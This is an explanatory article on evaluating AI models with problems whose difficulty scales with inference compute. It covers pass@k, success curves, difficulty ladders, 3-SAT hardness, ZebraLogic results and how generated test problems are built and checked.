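# Evaluations whose difficulty scales with the compute given to the model

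## What does it mean for an evaluation's difficulty to scale with compute?

An evaluation of an AI model consists of a set of problems and a rule for scoring the answers. When many developers use the same set to compare their models, it becomes a benchmark. For language models that reason before they answer, a benchmark score depends on both the model and how much computation the tester allows, because a model that fails a problem after a minute may solve it after an hour. Evaluations whose difficulty scales with compute measure that dependence. The tester orders problems from easy to hard, sets how much computation the model may use on each, and records how the score changes as difficulty or computation increases.

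### Tokens, reasoning and agents

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI estimates that a token is roughly four characters, or three-quarters of an English word. A model produces its output one token at a time, so the token count is a convenient measure of inference compute (also known as test-time compute), the computation a trained model uses to answer a question. The measure is rough because different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens, and a large model does more arithmetic per token than a small one. A budget is the most inference compute a model may use on one problem, in tokens unless another unit is named.

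Most of those tokens now go into reasoning. Before it answers, the model writes out intermediate steps, often hidden from the user, and reads the earlier steps as it produces each new one. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2025) gives the theoretical reason why this helps. A transformer, the design behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each token, which limits how many operations it can carry out in sequence. Written reasoning lifts this limit because the model can write down a result and build on it.

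Agents use even more compute. An agent is a model connected to tools such as a command line. It repeatedly takes an action, reads the result and chooses the next action, sometimes for thousands of steps. According to Anthropic's product page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, a model released in November 2026, the model can run engineering work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are additional model runs that each do part of the job.

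### One long attempt or many short ones

Serial scaling uses extra compute for one longer attempt, while parallel scaling uses it for several independent attempts. With 100,000 tokens, for example, a tester can give the model one attempt of that length or ten independent attempts of 10,000 tokens each. Which is better depends on the problem. If a solution takes 40,000 tokens to work out, all ten short attempts fail, but the long one could succeed. If 5,000 tokens are enough but only one initial approach in five works, the probability that at least one of the ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. The single long attempt then succeeds only if the model starts with a good approach or realizes that its approach is bad and switches.

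Liu and colleagues use Sudoku to illustrate the difference between parallel and serial problems. In an easy puzzle, many blanks can be filled independently, so ten solvers finish sooner than one. In a hard puzzle, each blank depends on the others, so extra solvers mostly wait. Formally, they define a problem as parallel if a circuit of reasonable size can solve it in a number of layers that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input length, and as inherently serial otherwise. Most complexity theorists believe that some efficiently solvable problems are inherently serial, but nobody has proved it. This conjecture concerns the worst case, so particular instances may still have shortcuts.

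In practice, working longer in sequence is not reliably better than making parallel attempts. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De et al., 2026) compared independent answers with chains in which the model saw one or more of its earlier answers and tried again. Independent answers did better on competition mathematics and programming problems. A likely cause is that models explored less when they could see an earlier answer, and sometimes repeated it word for word. Prompt length did not explain the gap, since accuracy stayed at about 62% with up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code before the question. But the comparison gave both methods the same number of answers, not the same number of tokens, and later answers in a chain came with much shorter reasoning, so the chains also used less compute. These models were from 2025.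 *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested models released up to March 2026 and found that the advantage of parallel attempts varied by benchmark. An agent that works for days while directing subagents combines sequential and parallel work.

Some hybrid methods fit neither description. They score unfinished attempts and use more tokens only on the promising ones, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies them separately.

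### pass@k and the success curve

The usual measure for parallel scaling is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

and the score for a benchmark is the average over its problems. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used the measure on Codex, an early code-writing model, with 164 short programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each and 70.2% when it had 100. Three of the problems show where such a gain comes from. Codex's chance of solving them in one attempt was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Ten attempts raise those chances to practically 1, 0.84 and 0.05, and a hundred attempts lift the last to 0.39.

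Since p is unknown, testers have to estimate pass@k from samples. Putting the observed success rate into the formula gives an estimate that is too low on average. Chen and colleagues instead drew n attempts per problem (they used 200), counted the c correct ones, and computed 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct one.

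Newer models score higher with a single answer and still improve with more. Hariri and colleagues drew 80 answers per question from each of 20 configurations of openly downloadable models on 120 competition mathematics questions, and the median pass@k rose from 56% at k = 1 to 82% at k = 80. Qwen3.6, a 2026 model, reached 95% at k = 80 on a later set of 186 problems.

Two models that score the same with one attempt per problem can score very differently with more attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie et al., 2025) gives an example in which model A has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while model B always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both score 50% with one attempt. With ten, A scores 99.9% and B still scores 50%.

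All of this assumes a verifier, a program that checks whether a proposed answer is correct. Without one, there has to be another way to choose which attempt to submit. In the 120-question experiment, the model with the best single-attempt score produced a correct answer at least once in 80 attempts on 92% of questions, but its most frequent answer was correct on only 78%.

A success curve plots the share of problems solved against the compute used, for both serial and parallel scaling. McFadyen and colleagues build theirs by running each attempt up to a large cap and noting the token count at which the model first submits its best-scoring answer. The height of the curve at t tokens is the average score reached by that point, so the curve can never fall. A tester who instead runs the model afresh at each budget and scores only the final answer can get a curve that falls. The Decoder's *Anthropic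 claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*, a report on a model with five effort settings, includes a warning to users that higher effort can cost more and perform worse. With either method, if the curve is still climbing at the largest amount of compute tested, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do, as AISI's *More compute, more capability* points out.

### Three rungs and three budgets

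A difficulty ladder is a series of problem sets of one kind, ordered from easy to hard by a stated rule. Each set is a rung. The table below uses invented results to show the percentage of problems one model solves at three compute budgets on a ladder of three rungs, with 100 problems per rung.

| | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rung 1 (easy) | 97 | 99 | 99 |
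| Rung 2 (medium) | 0 | 45 | 80 |
| Rung 3 (hard) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first rung is so easy that neither extra compute nor a better model could raise the score much. The second rung is within reach at the two larger budgets, where the score changes with compute and could also change with the quality of the model. At 10,000 tokens, the score on this rung is zero, mostly because of budget-limited failures, meaning failures that a larger budget would have turned into successes. On the third rung, no tested budget was enough. Hariri and colleagues make the general point that a success curve is flat when the tasks are too easy or uniformly too hard, so only problems in between provide information about scaling.

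A tester who ran only the first column would see scores of 97, 0 and 0, and would naturally report that the model can't solve medium or hard problems, even though it can solve 80 of the 100 medium ones with a larger budget. The first column doesn't show which of the two zeros would rise with more compute. A single score can hide the same difference between problems. Of the 55 medium problems that the model fails at 100,000 tokens, it would solve 35 with a larger budget and still fail 20, assuming that it keeps its earlier successes. Real tests have the same problem. No model that AISI tried could complete a simulated cyberattack called The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

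The three zeros in the bottom row show only that a million tokens were not enough under the tester's rules. Ten million might be enough. The problems might also contain an error that makes them unsolvable, or a limit on time or the number of steps might have stopped the model while it still had tokens left.

### Three designs that look alike

"Harder problems, more compute" can describe three different experiments, which the table separates. Going down a column, the tester raises the difficulty and holds the compute budget fixed. This finds the difficulty at which the model stops succeeding on that budget, but as in the first column, the model may fail because it lacks the ability or because the budget is too small. These causes are hardest to distinguish when the length of the answer grows quickly with difficulty. Moving a tower of n disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes 2^n − 1 moves,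 so 10 disks need 1,023 moves and 20 disks need more than a million. A model that understands the pattern can still run out of tokens while writing out the moves. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) keeps its problems to a few pages of text for this reason.

Along a row, the tester keeps the same problems and raises the compute budget. This measures how much extra compute improves performance on those problems, but not on harder ones, and it gives no further information once performance reaches its ceiling.

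An evaluation can raise difficulty and token budget together by following a diagonal of the grid or, better, by filling in the whole grid. Here the scores on the diagonal are 97, 45 and 0. The diagonal costs less to run, but its scores depend heavily on how fast the budget grows relative to difficulty. If the budget grows more slowly than the problems require, scores fall because the model runs out of tokens, as they do down a column. If it grows faster, a model can keep a steady score without getting any better at the problems. Filling in the whole grid removes the need to guess the right rate in advance. Even for this small invented test, though, the 300 runs in the right-hand column would use 300 million tokens if the model used its whole budget every time, which would cost $12,000 at the $40 per million output tokens that Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2.

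### Why fixed tests wear out, and what search can fake

One reason to build evaluations whose difficulty scales with compute is that fixed benchmarks can saturate, meaning they no longer separate the models being compared. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks.

"Saturation" covers two conditions. Arkoudas and Batzoglou speak of ceiling saturation when the strongest two or three models score around 95% or more, and of discriminative saturation when most models score above 90%. A test with only ceiling saturation can still rank the weaker models, but it is little help in deciding which of the best two is better. Discriminative saturation makes a test useless for comparing models in general. Akhtar and colleagues further separate saturation from stagnation, where the top models' scores are statistically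 alike but well short of the ceiling. The bottom row of the table would show stagnation if several models all scored zero on it, and a larger budget might bring the differences back.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, had reached neither kind of saturation among the leading models by November 2026. Anthropic lists scores of 74.2% for Fable 5.2, 67.7% for its cheaper Opus 5.5 and 57.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, all with tools. Each model ran at its highest available effort, but the models may have used different numbers of tokens, which may explain some of the 17-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra.

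The other problem is that a higher score may come from more brute-force search alone, which means trying candidate answers one after another with little use of the problem's structure. By the formula above, pass@k approaches 1 as k grows for any problem where p is above zero, and Dragoi and colleagues argue that at large k it therefore reflects chance more than reasoning. One of their test sets has only 30 possible answers, and a program that picked among them at random would have a pass@100 of 97%.

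Raising the difficulty along with the budget does not fix this problem by itself. A tester could set a series of combination locks, each with one more digit than the last, and multiply the budget by ten each time. A program that tries every combination in order would still open every lock, however long the series.

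## How can a problem's difficulty be measured independently of the models tested?

Combination locks are easy to order by difficulty because the time needed to try every combination grows with the number of combinations. For most problems, though, the size, the number of possible answers and the work needed to find the right one grow at different rates, and one can rise while another falls. A tester building a ladder of problems therefore has to choose a difficulty index, the quantity used to order them.

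The difficulty index should not depend on the models under test. If a tester calls problems hard because those models fail them, the models do worse on hard problems by definition. A drop in score from one difficulty level to the next is a finding about the models only if the tester fixes the order of the levels in advance.

### Size, solution length and the number of candidates

The simplest measure is input size, such as the number of digits in a multiplication, cities on a delivery route or variables in a formula. It can be calculated without solving the problem. Within one family, it often predicts which sets of problems will take longer to solve, but not how much longer. For example, binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part that remains, so it needs about ten comparisons for a list of a thousand entries and only about twenty for a list of a million.

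Another measure is the length of the shortest solution, such as the fewest moves that solve a sliding puzzle. If the puzzle has few enough positions, a program can find this number by listing every position one move from the start, then two moves, and so on until it reaches the goal. A model that has to write down every move must output at least that many. But the Tower of Hanoi can have a long solution that is routine to produce, while the code to a six-digit lock is short but hard to find. The amount of computation may also depend little on the solution's length. The edit distance between two strings is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The standard method for finding it fills in a table with a cell for each pair of letters, one from each string, so two strings of 1,000 letters take a million cells whether they are 3 edits apart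 or 300.

The number of candidate answers predicts how much compute a brute-force search needs and how likely a lucky guess is. If one candidate in a million is correct, 100 different guesses have a 1-in-10,000 chance of including it. This measure overstates difficulty when a method exists that avoids most of the candidates. For example, ten numbers can be arranged in about 3.6 million orders, but a child can sort them without trying most of those orders.

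### P, NP and the worst case

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the work of solving them grows with the size of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as the square or the cube. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one that fast. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) uses the example of Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a finished one takes seconds.

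The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them would give one for every problem in NP. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as these, whether or not it is in NP.

When Basu and Sabin wrote on November 28, 2026, whether P equals NP was still an open question, and most computer scientists expect that the two classes differ. Related questions were being settled quickly. Five days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* as a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Basu and Sabin quote Aaronson as feeling, for the first time, that a proof of P ≠ NP itself is not far off.

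Even with that proof, a tester would not know how hard a particular problem is. Complexity classes concern the worst case, meaning the time an algorithm needs on the hardest input of each size, as the size grows without limit. The theory applies to a generalized Sudoku with grids of any size, but not to the ordinary 9×9 puzzle, because a program could store the answers to any finite set of puzzles. The hardest inputs may also be rare, and many inputs that people care about are manageable. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, credits AI and other advances with delivering most of the benefits that people had hoped for from P = NP, while cryptographic codes remain unbroken.

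A problem's theoretical difficulty can change without making it easier in practice, as a result from October 2026 shows. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, explains the hypothesis as the claim that the worst-case time for solving a Boolean satisfiability problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula, is exponential. An OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis by finding an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than that. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, found that the version achieving the main theorem's bound still uses exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. That is far more than any computer could store, so the algorithm doesn't make any formula that people could write down easier to solve.

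*NPHardEval* (2023) is an early benchmark that graded its problems by complexity class. It had 900 questions from nine tasks, three each from P, the NP-complete problems and the NP-hard problems, with ten levels of difficulty. It tested 12 models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2, which are now several generations old. The levels are easier to defend than the order of the classes, because they can compare larger and smaller versions of the same task, whereas a small NP-hard problem can take less work than a large problem in P. For example, the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, is one of the NP-hard tasks, but five cities allow only 12 possible trips, few enough to compare by hand. Edit distance is one of the tasks in P, but it takes a million table cells for the two long strings above.

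The distinction between the benchmark's upper two classes is even weaker. The benchmark classifies the traveling salesman problem as NP-complete when the question is whether a trip within a given distance exists, and as NP-hard when the question is which trip is shortest. But someone who could answer the yes-or-no version quickly could also find the shortest distance quickly, by repeatedly halving the range of possible distances. If the distance is a whole number from 1 to 1,000, ten yes-or-no answers are enough.

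### Where random 3-SAT is hard

The best-studied example of difficulty that depends on more than size is 3-SAT, an NP-complete satisfiability problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses. Each clause gives a desired value for each of three variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and holds if at least one of them has its desired value. This example fails only when A is false, B is true and C is false, so it rules out one of the eight combinations. A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of values makes every clause hold.

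Take ten variables, which have 2^10 = 1,024 possible assignments. Each random clause rules out an eighth of them, so after m clauses the average number of assignments left is

1,024 × (7/8)^m.

With 20 clauses, about 71 assignments satisfy the formula on average, and a solver can usually find one without much backtracking. With 80 clauses, the average is 0.02, so fewer than one formula in 40 has any solution. With 43 clauses, the average is 3.3. Some of these formulas have several solutions and others have none, and a solver needs a substantial search to find out which.

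In large random formulas, the change from satisfiable to unsatisfiable is abrupt, which physicists call a phase transition. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about 4.267 clauses per variable, where a random formula is equally likely to have a solution or not. Well below that ratio nearly every formula is satisfiable, and well above it nearly none is. For ten variables, the ratio gives the 43 clauses of the example, but 4.267 is the limit for very large formulas. In small ones, the change is gradual and its midpoint is at a somewhat higher ratio.

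The time a solver needs peaks near the same ratio, as Hazra and colleagues show with MiniSAT, a standard solver. When there are few clauses, most early choices can still lead to a solution. When there are many, a bad choice produces a contradiction almost immediately, so the solver soon abandons that branch. Near the threshold, the solver can assign many variables before a bad early choice produces a contradiction.

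A longer formula can therefore be easier. Among random formulas with 300 variables, those with about 1,280 clauses are typically the hardest. A formula with 2,400 clauses is nearly twice as long, but a solver will normally solve it much faster. If a tester kept 300 variables and tried to raise the difficulty by adding clauses, the problems would become harder at first and then easier. Raising both numbers together, with the ratio of clauses to variables held near 4.267, avoids this. Hazra and colleagues tested several language models and found that closeness to the threshold explained their failures better than size or reasoning depth alone.

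However, the threshold is a property of random formulas. A formula that encodes a timetable or a circuit has structure, so its ratio of clauses to variables may be a poor predictor of its difficulty.

### The effort of a standard solver

For structured problems, a tester can run a solver on each one and record how much work it does. Many solvers build on DPLL, a 1962 procedure named after its inventors' initials. It gives one variable a value, follows the consequences, and goes back to try the other value when it meets a contradiction, called a conflict. After each conflict, modern versions also add a clause that prevents the same mistake elsewhere in the search. The number of conflicts is a convenient measure of difficulty because, unlike running time, it does not depend on the computer's speed.

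Solver effort has an advantage over size and complexity class because it is measured on the individual problem, but it also depends on the solver. For example, a person can see by counting that a formula placing 20 pigeons in 19 holes, with no more than one pigeon in each, is impossible to satisfy. Solvers of this type need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of pigeons, unless someone adds special techniques for counting. Among the easiest problems, the index assigns the same difficulty to every problem that the solver finishes without a conflict, even if one takes five deductions and another takes fifty.

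### ZebraLogic and its two indices

*ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) measured both the number of candidate solutions and solver effort for the same 1,000 logic-grid puzzles. Each puzzle has a row of houses, and the task is to work out from clues who lives in each house and that person's other attributes, such as their drink, pet and hobby. Each value of an attribute belongs to exactly one house.

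One of their examples has three houses and three attributes (name, drink and hobby). Eric drinks milk, the cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker, and the milk drinker is not in house 2. House 1 has no neighbor on its left, so Eric must be in house 3 and the cook in house 2. Arnold is not in house 1, so he is in house 2 and Peter is in house 1. The last two clues, that Arnold drinks water and the photographer is not in house 1, determine the remaining drink and hobbies.

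A puzzle with N houses and M attributes has (N!)^M candidates, because each attribute's values can be arranged in N! orders. The example has 6^3 = 216, although the chain of deductions never needs to consider more than a few. A grid with three houses and four attributes has 1,296 candidates, while one with four houses and three attributes has 13,824, even though both have 12 cells. The second index is the number of conflicts that Z3, a widely used solver, encounters, averaged over 32 runs per puzzle. A puzzle with no conflicts can usually be solved one deduction at a time, as in the example, while one with many conflicts requires the solver to make assumptions and retract them.

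The puzzles cover all 25 grid sizes from 2×2 to 6×6, with 40 of each. A program makes each puzzle by filling in a random solution, listing the clues that are true of it, and removing clues while checking that only one solution remains. Each prompt included a worked example before the puzzle, and a model got credit only if it filled in the whole grid correctly. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, grouped by the number of candidates.

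| Model | All | Under 10^3 | 10^3 to 10^6 | 10^6 to 10^10 | 10^10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 12.8 | 39.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 24.9 | 67.8 | 10.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 32.6 | 81.3 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o, one attempt | 31.7 | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o, any of 128 attempts | 69.1 | 99.7 | 92.9 | 49.0 | 7.0 |
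| o1-preview | 71.4 | 98.1 | 88.2 | 59.5 | 17.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.7 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
| o1 | 81.0 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 |

The first three rows are versions of one model in different sizes, and the third has about 50 times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) as the first. On puzzles with fewer than a thousand candidates, the extra size more than doubles the score. Beyond about a million candidates, the benefit almost disappears, and the two larger versions each solve 3 puzzles out of 200. Lin and colleagues call this rapid decline in scores the "curse of complexity", and they also saw it when they ordered the puzzles by Z3 conflicts. Most models struggled once a puzzle had more than about 10 million candidates or 20 conflicts.

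Model size might still help with hard puzzles, despite the scores near zero. None of the three Llama models was trained in long reasoning, and each had a single attempt, so their scores might rise with more compute, as might the zeros in the bottom row of the three-budget table.

When Lin and colleagues drew 128 answers per puzzle from GPT-4o and counted the puzzle as solved if any answer was correct (pass@128), the score for puzzles with between a million and ten billion candidate solutions rose from 2.5% to 49%. Random guessing can't account for this, since 128 guesses among a million candidates would succeed about once in 8,000 tries. For the largest puzzles, GPT-4o's score reached only 7%, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini remained at zero.

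Choosing the correct answer was harder. Taking the most common answers from 32 attempts raised GPT-4o's overall score from 31.7% to 38.0%, and 128 attempts brought no further gain. Using a reward model, a separate model trained to rate answers, gave 33.9%. Asking GPT-4o to look for mistakes in its own answer gave 33.0%, and asking again lowered this to 32.1%. For logic puzzles, these methods are weak substitutes for a program that checks a completed grid against the clues, which testers already have. Because each puzzle has only one solution, any grid that passes is correct. With such a verifier, 69.1% is a realistic score.

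One long attempt used far fewer tokens than many short ones. The reasoning model o1-preview wrote an average of about 5,300 hidden tokens and 400 visible ones per puzzle, while GPT-4o wrote 540. At that rate, 128 attempts by GPT-4o take about 70,000 tokens, 12 times as many as one attempt by o1-preview, and score slightly lower overall. This doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the two models were also trained differently. The comparison between o1 and DeepSeek-R1 is also uneven, because Lin and colleagues took the best of three runs for o1 but ran R1 only once.

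The Z3 index predicted how many hidden tokens o1-preview would use. The model used roughly 400 per conflict up to about 20 conflicts, and the total leveled off beyond 30. Lin and colleagues suggest that the model may have reached its maximum reasoning capacity. It may also have learned in training to stop at around that length. The researchers could not set the number of hidden tokens, so they could not test whether longer attempts would have succeeded. The model also tended to write more on the puzzles it got wrong, but those were mostly harder, so this is not evidence that the extra reasoning did harm.

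The paper attributes the decline to inherent constraints in the models of its time. Its table gives reason to doubt this, because the score on the largest puzzles rises from 0.5% for GPT-4o to 42.5% for o1, a model from the same company and year. The ceilings in the table are those of the first reasoning models and earlier models. By November 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic were settling decades-old questions in complexity theory.

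### Steps that have to follow one another

A tester can measure how much of the work must happen in sequence by writing down a solution as a set of operations, noting which ones need the results of others, and counting the operations on the longest chain. The numbers of candidates and conflicts don't measure this. For example, adding 1,024 numbers one by one takes a chain of 1,023 additions. Adding them in pairs, then repeatedly adding the sums in pairs, also takes 1,023 additions, but the longest chain is only 10. The chain's length therefore depends on the method. A short chain in one method proves that the problem doesn't require the longer chain of another, but a long chain is much weaker evidence that the problem requires one, because someone may find a better method.

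Some tasks appear to have no shortcut. If a program scrambles a number 1,000 times, each time starting from the previous result, nobody knows a general way to get the final value without computing the intermediate ones. The number of steps in such a task predicts how long a single attempt has to be, but not how hard each step is. A thousand routine steps may be easier for a model than a proof with one difficult idea.

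Theoretical results also connect the number of sequential steps to the power of written reasoning. Hazra and colleagues summarize the main ones, which describe computations as circuits of simple logical operations called gates. A transformer that has to answer immediately can compute only what certain circuits whose number of layers stays fixed however long the input is can compute. It therefore can't solve some problems in P, including 2-SAT (satisfiability with two variables per clause), unless two complexity classes that most theorists think are different are equal.

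Writing out reasoning steps raises the limit on what a transformer can solve, and with T steps it can solve problems that a circuit with T gates can solve. Roughly, the model works through the circuit one gate at a time, looking up each gate's inputs in the earlier steps and writing down its output for later use. If the number of steps can grow as a fixed power of the input size, the model can solve every problem in P. Nobody knows whether that many steps would be enough for all of 3-SAT. They would not be if, as most theorists expect, solving 3-SAT in general requires circuits that grow faster than any fixed power of the input size.

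These results show that a transformer with suitable parameters exists, but not that training will find those parameters. They also assume that each intermediate step is correct. If a model gets 99.9% of its steps right and never notices an error, it completes a chain of 1,000 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. A model that checks its work can do better, but it uses more tokens. The results also concern the worst case, so they don't give the number of tokens that a particular puzzle requires. Lin and colleagues write that the tokens needed for their puzzles may grow exponentially with size because the general problem is NP-complete, but NP-completeness alone does not imply exponential growth, even if P and NP are different.

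### Difficulty estimated from other models' results

Many problems have no standard solver and no obvious count of steps. For these, a tester can estimate difficulty from the results of other models, using item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for scoring exams. Its simplest form, the Rasch model, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each problem a difficulty b on the same scale. The probability of a correct answer is

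1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

A model whose ability equals the problem's difficulty succeeds half the time. Its success rate is 73% if its ability is one unit higher and 27% if it is one unit lower. A program searches for the abilities and difficulties that make a table of observed successes and failures most likely. A problem that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty. The method accounts for which models attempted each problem, so a problem does not look easy merely because only strong models tried it.

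*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) estimated the difficulty of 500 programming, 500 mathematics and 500 satisfiability problems from repeated attempts by 32 models, with a separate scale for each subject. The resulting order was then compared with existing labels using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.55 with ratings from the programming contest site Codeforces, 0.42 with the five levels of the mathematics set and 0.56 with the number of clauses in the satisfiability problems.

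The indices thus agree only moderately, so a ladder built on one would put many problems on a different rung than a ladder built on another. The correlations don't show which index measures difficulty poorly. Five levels are too few to order 500 problems finely, and human contestants may struggle with different things than models do. In the satisfiability set, clause count omits the number of variables, which is needed to tell how close a formula is to the hard region.

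Item response theory estimates a problem's difficulty from the results of a particular group of models, so the estimate depends on that group. If every model in the group was bad at counting letters, a spelling question would look hard for reasons that might not apply to a newer model. The estimate also depends on the token budget, because a problem that the group failed for lack of tokens gets the same score as one that it could not have solved with any number. The Rasch model also assumes that problems have the same order of difficulty for every model, which is false when one model is strong in geometry and another in algebra. To keep the difficulties independent of the model under test, the tester has to leave that model out when estimating them.

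The method stops working at the top of a ladder, where no model in the group has ever solved the problems. Raising the estimated difficulty of an unsolved problem always improves the fit to the results, so the results set only a minimum difficulty and can't be used to rank two unsolved problems. For these problems, the tester needs a measure that does not depend on anyone's success rate, such as solver effort or, for work like software projects, where no such solver exists, the time that skilled people take.

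## How is a ladder of generated problems built and checked?

Once a tester has a difficulty index, they need problems for every rung. People can write a few hundred by hand, but a generator, a program that produces new problems at a chosen difficulty, can make as many as the tester wants. Because the problems are new for each test, a model can't have memorized the answers.

### From a problem family to a scored answer

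*RLVE* (2025) is a collection of generated problems for training language models. Each problem family has a text template, a generator that fills it in, and a verifier. A whole number sets the difficulty. In the sorting family, for example, the template asks the model to sort an array in ascending order, and a higher number makes the array longer. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of more than 100 generators and verifiers of this kind, for subjects from algebra to games.

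To turn a family of problems into a ladder, the tester chooses the settings for each rung, such as lists of 10, 20 and 40 numbers. The program then draws a random instance, confirms that it has an answer, writes it into the template, sends it to the model and runs the verifier on the reply. After running many instances per rung, the tester checks whether the higher rungs were harder.

Sorting problems are mostly easy to build and check, because every list has a sorted order and a program can check it in one pass. The verifier must also check that the output contains the same numbers as the input, since otherwise it would accept an empty list. For NP-complete problems, it is harder to generate instances that have a solution but don't reveal it.

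### Hiding a solution in a 3-SAT formula

Near the threshold, about half of all random 3-SAT formulas have no solution, so a tester who asks for a satisfying assignment has to discard those. A solver can identify them, but as Achlioptas, Jia and Moore point out in *Hiding Satisfying Assignments* (2004), the ladder can then contain only formulas small enough for the solver to finish. The tester can avoid this limit by choosing a solution first and then writing a formula that it satisfies.

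Suppose the program picks this solution for five variables: A true, B false, C true, D true, E false. It then draws three variables at random, say A, B and D. There are eight possible clauses on these variables, and only one, "A is false, or B is true, or D is false", fails under the hidden solution. The program adds one of the other seven at random and repeats the process until the formula is long enough. The hidden solution satisfies every clause, so the formula is solvable at any size, and nobody had to solve it. The verifier checks that the model's assignment satisfies each clause. It should accept any assignment that does, because the formula may have other solutions.

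Leaving out that one clause makes the formula easier to solve. Of the eight possible clauses, setting A to true satisfies four, and setting it to false satisfies the other four. The excluded clause is one that false would satisfy, so A's hidden value satisfies four of the remaining seven and the opposite value satisfies three. The same holds for every other variable. A solver can therefore guess each variable by choosing the value that satisfies more clauses. This guess matches the hidden value 70% of the time if a variable appears in 13 clauses, about the average near the threshold, and about 93% of the time if it appears in 101. Achlioptas and colleagues found that WalkSAT, a solver that starts from a random assignment and changes one variable at a time, solves such formulas much more easily than satisfiable random formulas of similar size.

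Their remedy was to hide two opposite solutions. This also rules out the clause in which all three values match the first solution, so each value appears equally often in the remaining six clauses. In their tests, these formulas were about as hard as ordinary random ones. However, Jia, Moore and Strain reported in *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively* (2005) that WalkSAT solves them in polynomial time, because a few variables that agree with one of the solutions pull their neighbors toward it.

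Jia and colleagues instead hide one solution and make the clauses that match it in more places rarer. A clause with t matching values gets a weight of q^t, where q is less than 1. Of the seven allowed clauses, three match in one place, three in two and one in all three. For each variable, the clauses containing its hidden value have a total weight of q + 2q² + q³, and those containing the opposite value have 2q + q². These are equal when q² + q = 1, or q ≈ 0.618, so counting how often each value appears doesn't reveal the solution. Formulas made this way took a conventional solver about as long as random formulas with no hidden solution, and WalkSAT's running time grew exponentially with their size. With a smaller q, the wrong value appears more often than the hidden one, which misleads solvers that rely on these counts.

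### Problems with no answer, or several

If the generator doesn't build in a solution, the tester needs another way to make sure one exists. In 2025, one widely discussed test marked models wrong on River Crossing puzzles that had no solution.

In *BEYONDBENCH*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) ran a solver on every instance of their 44 tasks and skipped any instance that had no solution. If an instance had several solutions, the program listed them all and accepted any of them. A complete list is practical only for small problems. There are 92 ways to place eight queens on an 8×8 chessboard so that none attacks another, but 365,596 ways to place 14 queens on a 14×14 board. For a puzzle like this, checking the model's answer against the rules is simpler.

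BeyondBench also adjusts the size of a problem to the model's token limit. Each Tower of Hanoi move takes about 12 tokens to write, so a solution takes 3,060 tokens for 8 disks and 12,276 for 10. If the estimate exceeds 85% of what the model can output, the program reduces the problem size by a fifth and checks again. This prevents some failures caused by running out of tokens, but two models with different limits may get problems of different sizes under the same label, which makes their scores hard to compare.

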